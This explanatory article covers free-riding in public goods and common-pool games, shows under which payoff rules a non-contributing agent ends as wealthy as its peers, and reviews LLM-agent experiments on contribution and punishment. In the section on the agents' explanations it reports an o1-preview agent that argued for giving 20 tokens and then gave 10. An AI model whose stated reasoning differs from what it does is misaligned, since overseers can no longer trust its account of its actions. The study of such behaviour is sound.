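# Free-riding under equally shared payoffs: language-model agents that contribute nothing and end as wealthy as their peers

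## Public goods, shared resources and symmetric payoffs

Free-riding is taking a share of a jointly produced benefit while contributing little or nothing to it. People free-ride when they enjoy street lighting but avoid the tax that pays for it, or take credit for a group project without doing the work. Researchers now also look for free-riding among agents whose decisions come from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. In a typical experiment, each agent holds some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. A program then enlarges the pool and divides it equally among all the agents, whether or not they contributed.

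A withholder is an agent that contributes nothing, for whatever reason. It may be exploiting the others, it may have misread the rules, or it may never have returned a usable answer. In the standard public goods game, a withholder finishes richer than the agents that contributed. When a simulation shows it finishing exactly as wealthy as they do, the cause is the payoff rule or what the program counts as wealth.

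### Origins of the free-rider problem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, people have recognised the problem in particular settings for millennia, arguably since Glaucon's argument in Plato's *Republic*. The modern literature starts with *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which the economist Mancur Olson challenged the assumption that people with a common interest will act together to pursue it. He wrote that, unless a group is very small or uses coercion or some other special device, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that this argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

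Three years later, the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) described a pasture open to all. Each herdsman keeps the whole gain from an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals. Hardin thought the arrangement could work for centuries while war, poaching and disease held the numbers down, but that the pasture would fail once they stopped doing so. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined the institutions through which people do manage to look after a shared resource.

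Olson's members fail to produce something and Hardin's herdsmen fail to preserve something. Experimenters have a separate game for each.

### The public goods game

In a public goods game, players give tokens to a pool that the experimenter multiplies and divides among all of them. Contributing here has its everyday sense of handing something over. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, use the standard linear payoff for their LLM agents. With r for the multiplier, it reads:

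payoff_i = e − c_i + (r/N) × (sum of all contributions)

The endowment e is the number of tokens each player receives at the start of a round. Player i contributes c_i tokens, from 0 to e, and keeps the rest. N is the number of players, and the sum runs over all of them, including player i. The last term expresses the equal-split rule, so it has the same value for every player, whatever each one gave.

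If player i contributes one more token, the part it keeps shrinks by 1 and its share of the pool grows by r/N, so its payoff changes by r/N − 1. This is a loss whenever r/N is below 1. The change does not depend on what the other players contribute, so giving nothing is then the best reply to anything they do. The group's total payoff, however, is N × e + (r − 1) × (sum of all contributions), so every token contributed makes the group richer as long as r is above 1. The dilemma therefore exists only when r is between 1 and N. Three agents with a multiplier of 4 face no dilemma, because each token returns 4/3 of a token to the agent that gives it.

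A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the public goods game, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing.

A numerical example makes the conflict plainer. It uses the endowment of 20 tokens and the multiplier of 1.6 that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues chose, with a group of four to keep the figures round.

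| What the four players do | Each contributor ends with | Each withholder ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three give 20, one gives 0 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| All give 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

The lone withholder gains 12 tokens by its choice, and the other three each lose 8 as a result. It ends 20 tokens ahead of each of them, which is the amount it held back. The lead would equal the amount held back with other figures too, because every player receives the same share. That share cancels when one player's payoff is subtracted from another's, leaving only the difference in contributions.

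The ratio r/N is called the marginal per-capita return. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) defines it more generally as the ratio of benefit to cost for an individual who moves one token from a private account to the group account. In this example it is 0.4, so a player who contributes a token gets 0.4 of a token back.

Olson's argument had led people to expect more free-riding in larger groups, but a "large group" can mean more people or a smaller return to each. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) varied the two separately, in groups of 4 and 10. A higher marginal return led to less free-riding. Larger groups did worse when the return fell as the group grew, but the experiment gave no statistical support for an effect of numbers alone. Isaac and colleagues later tested groups of up to 100, in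 87 experiments with 1,908 subjects, and found that groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. Human players did not generally behave as the equilibrium predicts. They contributed substantial amounts under some conditions and far less under others.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, hold the multiplier at 2 while the group grows from 4 agents to 256, so the marginal per-capita return drops from 0.5 to about 0.008. Any difference in behaviour between their small and large groups could come from group size, the lower return, or both.

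### The common-pool resource game

A common-pool resource is a shared stock that each player can harvest and that collapses if players take too much. A player's contribution is the amount they could have taken but left in place, rather than anything they hand over.

Willis and colleagues use a compact version in which each player chooses every round between a restrained harvest, which takes S/(2N) from a stock of size S, and an intensive harvest, which takes twice as much. The remainder, R, then grows by 2R × (1 − R/k), with the stock capped at k, the most the resource can sustain.

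Four players share a full stock of 16 units. If they all hold back, each gets 2 units a round, and the remaining half of the stock grows back to 16 before the next round. If they all harvest intensively, each gets 4 units in the first round and nothing afterwards. If one player harvests intensively throughout and the other three hold back, the equations give the intensive harvester about 46 units over the 20 rounds that Willis and colleagues use, and each of the others about 23. Each player would have received 40 if all four had held back.

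The player who contributes nothing again ends twice as rich as its peers. But it earns only modestly more than it would if everyone held back, and that gain comes early. From the thirteenth round, the stock is so small that even the double portion yields less than 2 units. In the public goods game, free-riding doesn't reduce what is available later, because each round starts from a fresh endowment. What counts as good behaviour also depends on timing. The last round has no future harvest to protect, so the group's total is highest if everyone holds back for 19 rounds and then takes all that remains.

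### How an LLM simulation runs

Because a language model takes in and produces text, a program has to describe the game in words and convert the model's answer into a move. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe their program in enough detail to follow one round.

The program first writes a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt gives the rules, including the payoff formula, and the agent's cumulative payoff. It then lists the agent's last five rounds, with the reasons the agent gave at the time. It also shows what the other agents contributed and earned, under labels that the program reshuffles every round so that no agent can form a relationship with another. The prompt ends by asking how many tokens the agent will contribute, and it requires a reply with one field for the reasoning and one for the number.

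Software called a parser extracts the number from the model's reply as the agent's move and saves the reasoning for later analysis. Each agent chooses without seeing the others' current moves. Once all the moves are in, the program applies the payoff formula, adds each result to that agent's balance and records the round in a history that goes into the next prompt. The experiment puts seven agents through 15 such rounds, with a further stage in which agents can punish or reward one another. The model retains no information between calls, so an agent's only record of earlier rounds is what the program includes in its prompt.

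Willis and colleagues call the model much less often. They ask it once for a strategy in ordinary language, then have the same model translate that strategy into code. The code takes the history of the game as input and returns a move, and it plays all 20 rounds without calling the model again. This makes groups of hundreds practical and lets a person read the strategy before anyone uses it. However, an agent can adapt only in ways that its code already provides for.

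In both designs, the program calculates an agent's recorded wealth using only the entries in the payoff formula. These leave out the cost of computing, so an agent that writes three pages of deliberation before contributing is charged no more than one that answers in a word.

Tokens also mean less to an LLM agent than to a human subject. Isaac and colleagues rewarded their subjects in cash or, more often, in points towards a course grade, so a student who held back a token stood to gain. An LLM agent has only the prompt and what it learned in training to go on. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately leave any goal out of their prompts, so a contribution of zero is weak evidence of greed, since nobody has asked the model to get rich. Willis and colleagues ask for strategies with either a selfish or a collective attitude, and there a zero may only show that the model followed instructions.

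Missing responses can be recorded as zero contributions. Isaac and colleagues ran many of their experiments over several weeks, and some students missed a deadline. The software then put all of those students' tokens in the private account, as the instructions had explained, so some students who appear to have withheld their tokens may have forgotten to respond. Researchers running LLM simulations must likewise decide how to handle unreadable replies. Willis and colleagues discard code that fails to run and have the model write it again from the same description. Recording a zero instead would count a formatting error as free-riding.

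### Two meanings of "symmetric payoffs"

Descriptions of these games often call the payoffs symmetric, which usually means that the same payoff rule applies to every player. Players who contribute different amounts can still earn different amounts.

A symmetric game has the same rules for every player. If two players swap choices, their payoffs swap too. Players who make the same choice therefore earn the same amount, but players who choose differently may not. The public goods game is symmetric. Whichever of the four players in the example withheld would have finished with 44 tokens, and the others with 24 each.

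The stronger property is a common payoff. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, define a common-payoff game as one in which all players receive the same payoff for every possible combination of actions. An idle player therefore receives the same payoff as the others, and if that player's idleness lowers the payoff, it lowers it equally for everyone.

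Neither equal payoffs nor symmetry implies the other. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile, with one group of passengers to take home and another to take to work. Auto has a permit only for the work entrance and Mobile only for the home entrance. If each drives where its permit is valid, both score 2; if they swap destinations, both score 0. The taxis always score the same, but the game is not symmetric because it matters which taxi goes where. If both taxis had both permits, the game would also be symmetric.

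Economists have confused the two as well. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, traces one case to a definition of symmetric games that Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin published in 1986. The definition reorders the players and their strategies in a way that, with three or more players, can match a player with someone else's choice. In a three-player public goods game, it would require the first player's payoff when only the first player withholds to equal the second player's payoff when only the third withholds, so a withholder would have to earn as much as a contributor. Ham proves that for three or more players the 1986 condition holds only if the game is symmetric and all players' payoffs are identical. The definition works for two players, which may be why the error is easy to miss.

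The two properties also create different incentives. Emmons and colleagues credit Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner with observing that in a common-payoff game, the outcome with the highest payoff is always a Nash equilibrium. No player can gain by deviating, because everyone already receives the highest possible payoff. In the public goods game, every player has a reason to deviate from the outcome that is best for the group.

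If the agents start with equal balances and the program records no other gains or costs, only a common payoff guarantees that they end with equal wealth. A symmetric game can also produce equal wealth, for instance when all four players give 20 tokens or all give none, but it may not when one player gives nothing and the others give something.

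## When an agent that gives nothing ends as wealthy as the rest

In the public goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, "rewards are distributed equally regardless of contribution". This is accurate about the pool, but under the usual rule an agent that gives nothing ends wealthier than the agents that gave, as the earlier four-player example showed. The quotation is easy to misread as saying that they all end equally wealthy.

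### The gap between two agents

In that example the withholder led by exactly the amount it had held back, because the equal share cancels out. For any two agents, i and j, the gap is:

payoff_i − payoff_j = (e − c_i) − (e − c_j) = c_j − c_i

The payoff gap between two agents in a round equals the difference in their contributions, regardless of the multiplier, the group size or the other agents' choices. If every round starts from a fresh endowment, these gaps add up, so the final difference in wealth equals the difference in total contributions. Over 15 rounds with 20 tokens each, an agent that never gives finishes 300 tokens ahead of one that always gives everything.

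Two agents who end equally wealthy under this rule must therefore have given the same total, though perhaps in different rounds. An agent that gave nothing can tie only with others that gave nothing.

The same subtraction works in any game where the payoff has one part that everybody receives and another that depends only on the agent's own choice. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes four farmers who can each spend $10 on an irrigation project, and each $10 spent raises the crop on each of the four farms by $8. If three farmers pay, they end with $14 each and the fourth ends with $24. The gap is the $10 that the fourth didn't spend. In the shared-harvest game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), an agent earns a third of what it harvests plus an equal share of what everyone leaves behind, so the gap between two agents is a third of the difference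 in their harvests.

However, an agent that gives nothing can finish ahead of its peers and still earn less than it would have by contributing. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tests 41 open-weight models in six economic games. In one of them, each of ten players picks an effort between 0 and 10 and receives twice the lowest effort anyone picked, minus its own effort. If nine players pick 10 and one picks 0, the nine end at −10 and the idle player at 0. If the idle player had also picked 10, all ten would have earned 10.

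The agent's final wealth can be compared with its peers' wealth and with what the agent would have had if it had given. Finding that it ended as wealthy as its peers doesn't show whether it would have been better off giving.

### One example under four payoff rules

Four agents can each give up to 10 units to a pool, and the multiplier is 1.6. Three give 10 and the fourth gives nothing. The rules differ in what the program does with the pool and with any units an agent keeps.

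| Payoff rule | Each giver's recorded wealth | The withholder's recorded wealth | Each agent's, had all four given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Kept tokens plus an equal share of the pool | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| B. Full pooling: kept tokens are shared out too | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16 |
| C. Unrecorded labour: only the equal share counts | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| D. Fixed prize of 64, once the group gives 30 units | 16 | 16 | 16 |

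Rule A is the standard public goods game. The pool of 30 grows to 48, each agent receives 12, and the withholder also has the 10 tokens it kept. Compared with contributing, the withholder gains 6 tokens and the others lose 4 each, so the group is 6 tokens poorer.

Rule A differs by only a few words from a rule under which everyone ends equally wealthy. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), the prompt tells each agent that it keeps the tokens it does not contribute, and defines the payoff as those tokens plus an equal share of a pool multiplied by 5. An agent that gives nothing therefore earns 20 more per round than one that gives all 20 of its tokens. If a programmer left the kept tokens out of the payoff, the same choices would earn both agents the same amount. An analyst can also make agents look equally wealthy under rule A by reporting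 only what the pool paid out. In the example, that figure is 12 for all four agents, although one of them holds 22.

### Full pooling

Under rule B, the program multiplies the contributions, adds the tokens that agents tried to keep, and divides the total equally among the agents. Here the total is 48 plus 10, or 58, so each agent receives 14.5. Every agent always receives the same amount, so this is a common payoff in the sense of the previous section.

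The withholder ends with less than the 16 it would have had by giving. Each token it withholds reduces the group's growth by 0.6 tokens, and a quarter of that loss, 0.15, falls on the withholder. There is no longer a free-rider problem, so an agent that still gives nothing has misunderstood the rule, failed to produce a usable answer, or cares about something the program does not count.

The incentive to contribute weakens as the group grows. In a group of 100 with the same multiplier, an agent loses only 0.006 tokens for each token it withholds. Even an agent that withholds everything loses so little that an experimenter would need a great many rounds to see the effect in its balance.

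Averaging a score over a team has the same effect. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), agents decide whether to pay to query for information that helps someone else. The main score for an episode averages rewards and query costs over all the agents, so by that score alone, an agent that paid for a query did as well as one that didn't.

### Labour that the program does not deduct

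Under rule C, agents contribute labour. Each unit adds 1.6 to the group's output. The program divides the output equally and deducts nothing for working. The three workers and the idle agent all end with a recorded wealth of 12.

Many group projects work this way. In one exercise in the CORE Econ chapter, three colleagues can each produce £90 of output at a cost of £40 in effort, and they share the output equally. If only two of them work, all three are paid £60, but after subtracting the cost of effort, the two who worked are £20 better off and the third is £60 better off. If all three had worked, each would have been £50 better off, so idling gained the third colleague £10 and cost each of the others £30.

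The payroll corresponds to recorded wealth, and the £40 to an unrecorded cost. Whether the idle agent in the four-agent example gained anything depends on how much a unit of labour costs it. Giving ten units would have raised its payout from 12 to 16, or 0.4 per unit. The agent therefore gains by idling if a unit of labour costs it more than 0.4. Idling is wasteful for the group if that unit costs less than the 1.6 it produces.

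| Cost of one unit of labour | Each worker, net of cost | The idle agent | Each agent, had all four worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | −8 | 12 | −4 |

Recorded wealth is 12 for everyone in all three rows. At a cost of 0.2, the idle agent ends ahead of the workers but worse off than if it had worked. At a cost of 1, it gains 6 by not working, and the others are worse off as a result. The figures at this cost are those of rule A minus 10, so the program is running an ordinary public goods game without recording the cost of contributing. At a cost of 2, the labour isn't worth doing, and the workers would have done better to stop too.

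Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams, after work by Bengt Holmström. In Malenfant's general statement, the conflict arises when an agent's effort costs less than it adds to the team's output but more than the agent's own share of that addition. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) uses the same arrangement, in which each member of a team receives an equal share of the output and bears the full cost of its own effort. In its example of a six-person team, each member receives a sixth of the value its effort creates. Self-interested members put in less effort as the team grows, and always less than would be best for the team.

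Malenfant points out that checking a claim, inspecting a plan or flagging a risk uses up tokens, time and computing power, often for another agent's benefit. This work is a burden to an LLM agent only if the agent itself gives something up to do it. If the operator pays for all the computing, and nothing in the agent's prompt, budget or training makes work a burden, then the agent loses nothing by working, and idleness only lowers its own payout. If the agent has a limited budget of tokens and needs them for a task of its own, each token it uses for the team leaves fewer for that task. Two simulations with identical wealth tables can differ in this respect, and a claim that the idle agent exploited the others depends on whether working would have been a burden to it.

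### A fixed prize

Under rule D, the group receives a prize of 64 if its members supply at least 30 units of labour, and nothing otherwise. The program again deducts nothing for the work. Three agents supply the 30 units, and all four agents get 16 each. The fourth agent's labour would not have increased the prize, so its idleness did not reduce anyone's payoff.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a free-rider reasons that it will receive the good anyway if the others produce it, and that its own contribution won't bring the good about if they don't. That reasoning holds for the fourth agent, given what the others have done, but not for the three workers, because if any one of them stopped, the total would drop to 20 units and all four agents would get nothing. As long as the 16 units each worker receives are worth more to it than the ten units of labour it contributes,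 no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

However, it is clear only afterwards whether the fourth contribution was redundant. If the agents choose simultaneously, one that withholds its contribution is betting that the other three will work. If a second agent makes the same bet, both lose.

When labour is costly, it also matters who does it. If the four agents had split the work equally, each would have supplied 7.5 units. By doing none, the idle agent avoids the cost of 7.5 units and leaves each of the others with 2.5 more to supply. The group does the same amount of work and wins the same prize either way, so no labour is wasted, unlike when labour goes unrecorded. But the idle agent may still have taken advantage of the others.

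An idle agent ends as wealthy as its peers only if the program leaves effort out of the payoff, and it shares in a prize only if the group can succeed without it. Neither condition holds in another of the games that Kumar and colleagues use. Ten players in two groups of five each draw up to 10 units from a shared pool to improve the quality of their own work. If both groups produce enough, each player gets 20, an equal share of 200. However, the program subtracts what each player drew from that player's payoff. It also calculates a group's production by multiplying the members' qualities, so a single player with zero quality reduces the whole group's production to zero. If nine players draw 6 units each and one draws nothing, no one gets the prize, and the nine end at −6 and the idle player at 0. If the last player had also drawn 6, all ten would have ended at 14.

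Agents can also end equally wealthy because they all lose everything. Kumar and colleagues include a game in which ten players must together put 100 tokens into a fund over ten rounds. If they succeed, each keeps what it has saved, so a player that gave nothing finishes ahead of each other player by the amount that player gave. If they fail, there is a 50% chance that they all lose their savings, which leaves the player that gave nothing with zero, like the rest.

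### A fine that closes the gap

Under rule A, a referee could fine the withholder 10 tokens. Its balance would drop from 22 to 12, level with the others, and the final balances would look just like those under unrecorded labour. Only a record of the fine distinguishes the two situations.

A fine above 6 tokens is enough to remove the temptation to withhold, because withholding gains the agent 6. A fine of 7 would still leave the withholder 3 tokens ahead of its peers. Where the fine goes also matters. If the referee takes 7.5 tokens from the withholder and gives 2.5 to each of the others, everyone ends with 14.5, compared with 16 under full pooling.

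When the agents do the punishing themselves, they would end equally wealthy only by coincidence. Under the rule that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use, each token an agent spends on punishment takes 3 tokens from the target. If the three givers in the example each spend 1 token punishing the withholder, it ends with 13 tokens and they end with 11 each. If they each spend 2, it ends with 4 and they end with 10 each. No whole number of tokens spent on punishment would leave all four equal.

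### Wealth that carries over between rounds

In the games described so far, agents start every round with a fresh endowment, but some simulations let them carry their wealth over. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adds what an agent receives from the pool to what it held back, and the total becomes its endowment for the next round. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also carry wealth over in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*. Their groups of ten agents start with 10 tokens each and play ten rounds with a multiplier of 3. In each round, an agent chooses what proportion of its current wealth to give.

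Every agent still receives the same shared payoff, but the agents no longer start each round with equal amounts. The gap between two agents after a round is therefore the difference in what they kept, which may not equal the difference in what they gave. The four-agent example below follows this rule with a multiplier of 1.6. Three agents give everything in every round, and one never gives.

| After round | Each giver | The withholder | Gap | Each agent, had all four always given |
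|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 22 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 36.4 | 22 | 25.6 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 53.7 | 36.4 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 321.5 | 259.6 | 1,099.5 |

If agents received a fresh endowment each round, the gap after ten rounds would be 100 tokens. Here it is almost 260, because the withholder keeps its entire balance each round and also collects a share of the pool.

The last column shows that from the fifth round on, the withholder has less than it would have had by giving. Tokens it puts into the pool make the other three agents richer. They then put their larger balances back into the pool, and some of that growth returns to the agent that gave. Withholding is still the better choice in the last round, because there are no later rounds in which the tokens could grow. An agent that gave everything for eight rounds and nothing in the last two would finish with about 1,563 tokens, more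 than it would get by always giving or never giving.

All of this assumes partners that always give everything. Left to themselves, the LLM agents in the experiment by Hu and colleagues gave around 55 per cent of their wealth at first and less as the rounds went by. The only agents that always gave everything were programmed to do so. The experimenters added at most two of them to a group of ten, to see whether the others would copy their generosity. Such an agent keeps nothing, so after every round it has only its share of the pool and no other agent can be poorer.

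Carry-over also allows an agent that withheld tokens in earlier rounds to end as wealthy as the rest. Suppose that all four agents in the example give everything in the fourth round. The whole sum passes through the pool, and each agent ends with 42.2 tokens, including the one that gave nothing in the first three rounds. Final wealth alone would not reveal that it had withheld. Because an agent's balance also affects how much it can give, Hu and colleagues finished with a separate one-off game, in which each agent could invest up to 10 tokens, to measure generosity independently of accumulated wealth.

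### Published runs with a planted withholder

No published run with LLM agents appears to show an agent that contributed nothing ending as wealthy as peers that contributed. The equal results above are calculated from the payoff rules.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that included an agent made to give nothing. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a review, describes a game among networked agents that all ran on the model Claude 2.1. The experimenters made one agent withhold everything and measured how much the others cut their own contributions. Agents two steps away in the network also cut theirs, but by less. The review also reports that some agents gave more after a free-rider joined, to make up for the loss. These results concern contributions, not wealth. Under rule A, each extra token an agent gave in response would widen the withholder's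 lead over it by one token.

### Telling exploitation from redundancy and self-harm

Suppose a simulation ends with equal balances, and its log records no contributions from one agent. A payoff equality index, which is 1 when all agents earn the same, would be 1 under full pooling, unrecorded labour or the fixed prize. To tell these apart, an analyst has to read the payoff formula and find out what happened to anything the agent held back.

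If the program pooled the payoffs and shared them equally, the agent that withheld its contribution harmed itself along with everyone else, so its equal wealth is not a sign that it exploited them. Under rule A, a fine that made the balances equal also left the withholding agent worse off than if it had contributed.

If the agent withheld labour that the program didn't deduct from its wealth, it could have exploited the others and still ended as wealthy as they did. This would be exploitation only if the burden of that labour would have outweighed the agent's own share of the proceeds, which is 0.4 per unit in the example. If the burden was smaller than that, the agent harmed itself here too by withholding the labour.

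If the prize was fixed and the other agents had already secured it, the missing contribution would have added nothing. In that case, the only possible complaint against the agent that gave nothing is that the work was a burden and it left its share to the others.

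## A public goods game with optional punishment

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents in a public goods game reward and punish one another at their own expense. They concluded that models trained to reason at length free-ride more than ordinary language models. This was true of most of the models they tested in early 2025, but newer experiments give reason to doubt that reasoning itself is the cause.

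### Two groups to choose from

The design follows an experiment with people that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006. In every round, each of seven agents first joins either a sanctioning group, whose members can reward and punish one another, or a sanction-free group, whose members cannot. Each agent then plays the standard public goods game within its own group, with 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6.

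Every agent also receives a separate allowance of 20 tokens. Agents in the sanctioning group can spend it to reward or punish one another. Each token spent adds 1 token to the target's payoff as a reward or removes 3 as a punishment. Agents keep whatever they don't spend, so members of the sanction-free group keep all 20. The game lasts 15 rounds.

If all seven agents join the same group and give everything, each gets 32 tokens from the pool and keeps its allowance, for a total of 52. If nobody gives anything, each ends the round with 40.

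Suppose all seven agents are in the sanction-free group, and six give 20 tokens while one gives nothing. The pool of 120 grows to 192, and each agent's share is about 27.4. With the allowance, each giver ends with 47.4 tokens. The withholder also keeps its 20 tokens, so it ends with 67.4. If the withholder had given 20 too, everyone would have ended with 52. By withholding, it gains 15.4 tokens and each of the others loses 4.6.

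If each of the six givers in the sanctioning group spent 1 token on punishing the withholder, the withholder would lose 18 tokens and end with 49.4, while the givers would each end with 46.4. The withholder would still be the richest agent in the group, but it would have ended with more by giving. If only five givers punished it, it would end with 52.4, slightly more than it would have had by giving. The giver that did not punish would end with 47.4 tokens, one more than each of the five that did. Punishment is therefore also a public good on which agents can free-ride, a problem that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call a second-order dilemma.

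Rewards move tokens from one agent to another without changing the total. Each token spent on punishment destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. The group is therefore richest when everyone contributes and nobody punishes.

The return on a contribution depends on how many agents join the same group. In a group of seven, an agent gets back 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, and in a group of two it gets back 0.8. An agent alone in its group gets back 1.6, so it has no reason to withhold. In the fourteenth round of one run, an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview correctly calculated what it would earn alone, but also claimed that contributing everything was best whatever the others did.

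### Which models gave

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the game between January and March 2025, and newer generations have since replaced the models they used. Four of the models were what they call traditional models, from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The others, all from OpenAI, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They ran one of these, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort.

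| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Choices of the sanctioning group | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
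| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

The people in the 2006 experiment gave 18.3 tokens on average, and only Llama-3.3-70B matched them. Every traditional model gave more on average than every reasoning model, but the reasoning models differed a good deal among themselves. Agents using o1-mini free-rode, which the study defines as giving 5 tokens or less, in more than two-thirds of their choices, while agents using o3-mini at medium effort never did. The average contribution from o3-mini rose with its reasoning effort, contrary to what one would expect if more reasoning meant less giving. However, the average at high effort comes from a single run, and low contributions were also most common at that setting.

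Payoffs depend on punishment as well as contributions, because punishment destroys tokens. Without punishment, an agent's average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. That is 48.2 for GPT-4o, whose agents hardly ever punished and earned 48.1. For o3-mini at high effort it is 47.5, but its agents earned only 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if none of them had contributed or punished. Under these rules, only punishment can account for the 10.6-token shortfall, so agents must have spent an average of about 2.6 tokens each on it per round.

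Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observe that models that joined the sanctioning group more often generally earned more. This pattern doesn't hold between o3-mini's low and medium effort levels. Its agents always joined that group at medium effort, but earned less than at low effort, where they joined it in 43 per cent of their choices.

### Four patterns over fifteen rounds

The four traditional models cooperated more as the game went on. One Llama agent gave 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and all 20 by the sixth. People in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, but all the models rewarded more often than they punished. GPT-4o's ratio of punishments to rewards rounds to zero.

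By contrast, agents using o1-mini moved toward free-riding. One of them joined the sanctioning group in the first round and gave 10 tokens. Others punished it, and it finished the round with a loss of about 10.7 tokens. In the second round it moved to the sanction-free group and gave nothing, explaining that the "optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride". It was still giving nothing in the tenth round, and by then the others in its group were giving little or nothing too. Punishment drove this agent out of the sanctioning group instead of making it give more.

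At low and medium effort, o3-mini hardly changed its behaviour. In one run at medium effort, all seven agents gave 10 tokens in every round, including the last. They each earned 46 tokens per round, 6 fewer than they could have earned, and each justified its choice by noting that the others had done the same.

The remaining pattern, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call unstable, is a swing between giving and withholding. They found it in o1-preview and in o3-mini at high effort. The evidence is only two runs, one for each model, because these models were expensive to run. The o1-preview run cost about $55, compared with 28 cents for a run with Llama.

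In the o1-preview run, every agent in the sanction-free group contributed nothing for three rounds in a row, and each received 40 tokens per round. They ended these rounds as wealthy as their peers only because their peers also contributed nothing.

### The agents' explanations

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the agents' explanations of their choices into 15 types. Among the increasingly cooperative models, 94.5 per cent of the explanations for contributions included a social reason, such as encouraging others to cooperate, compared with 33.1 per cent for o1-mini, the only increasingly defecting model. Economic reasons were about equally common, at 86.4 per cent for the cooperative models and 92.0 per cent for o1-mini, so the cooperative agents were also trying to earn tokens.

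Some agents may have misjudged how to raise their own payoff. One Llama agent wrote that giving all 20 tokens would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. In a group of seven, an agent that gives 20 tokens loses 15.4 tokens net, so giving could raise its payoff only if the others rewarded it. That is possible, since Llama agents gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. Still, a table of contributions can't distinguish an agent that gives because it misread the payoff formula from one that gives for the good of the group.

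An agent's explanation is also unreliable evidence of what it will do. In its last round, an o1-preview agent argued for giving 20 tokens and then gave 10. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against treating any of this behaviour as a sign of intent or moral reasoning.

### Punishment in newer experiments

People usually contribute less as a public goods game goes on and more when they can punish one another. Two studies from 2026 tested whether LLM agents do the same.

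*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the public goods game, groups of four played ten rounds, with each player receiving 20 points per round and a marginal per-capita return of 0.4. Human groups start by contributing about half of what they have and end at about 15 per cent. Of the eleven models with enough runs to analyse, eight started close to the human level, but none was close to it by the last round. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, and three stayed level. Only Qwen3-32B contributed less, falling from 15 per cent to nothing.

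In a separate set of runs, agents could also punish one another, at the same rate of 1 point spent for every 3 removed. In the median model, agents used punishment in 97 per cent of runs, and median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. That much punishment destroys 10 points per agent per round (2.5 spent and 7.5 removed), which is most of the 12 points that each agent would gain if everyone gave everything.

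Punishment also did not improve contributions the way it does among people. Last-round contributions fell in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment. They fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment and stayed the same in the two that never used it.

This correlation doesn't show that punishment caused the falls, because agents may have punished more when contributions were already dropping. Contributions also had less room to rise than in human groups, because several of the models gave almost everything by the last round even without punishment. That could explain why contributions didn't rise, but not why some fell so far.

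To explain this lack of adjustment, Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that an LLM agent takes its level of reasoning from what its training associates with that type of game, then keeps to it whatever the other players do. The levels come from level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps of reasoning about others they take. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level-1 players, and so on.

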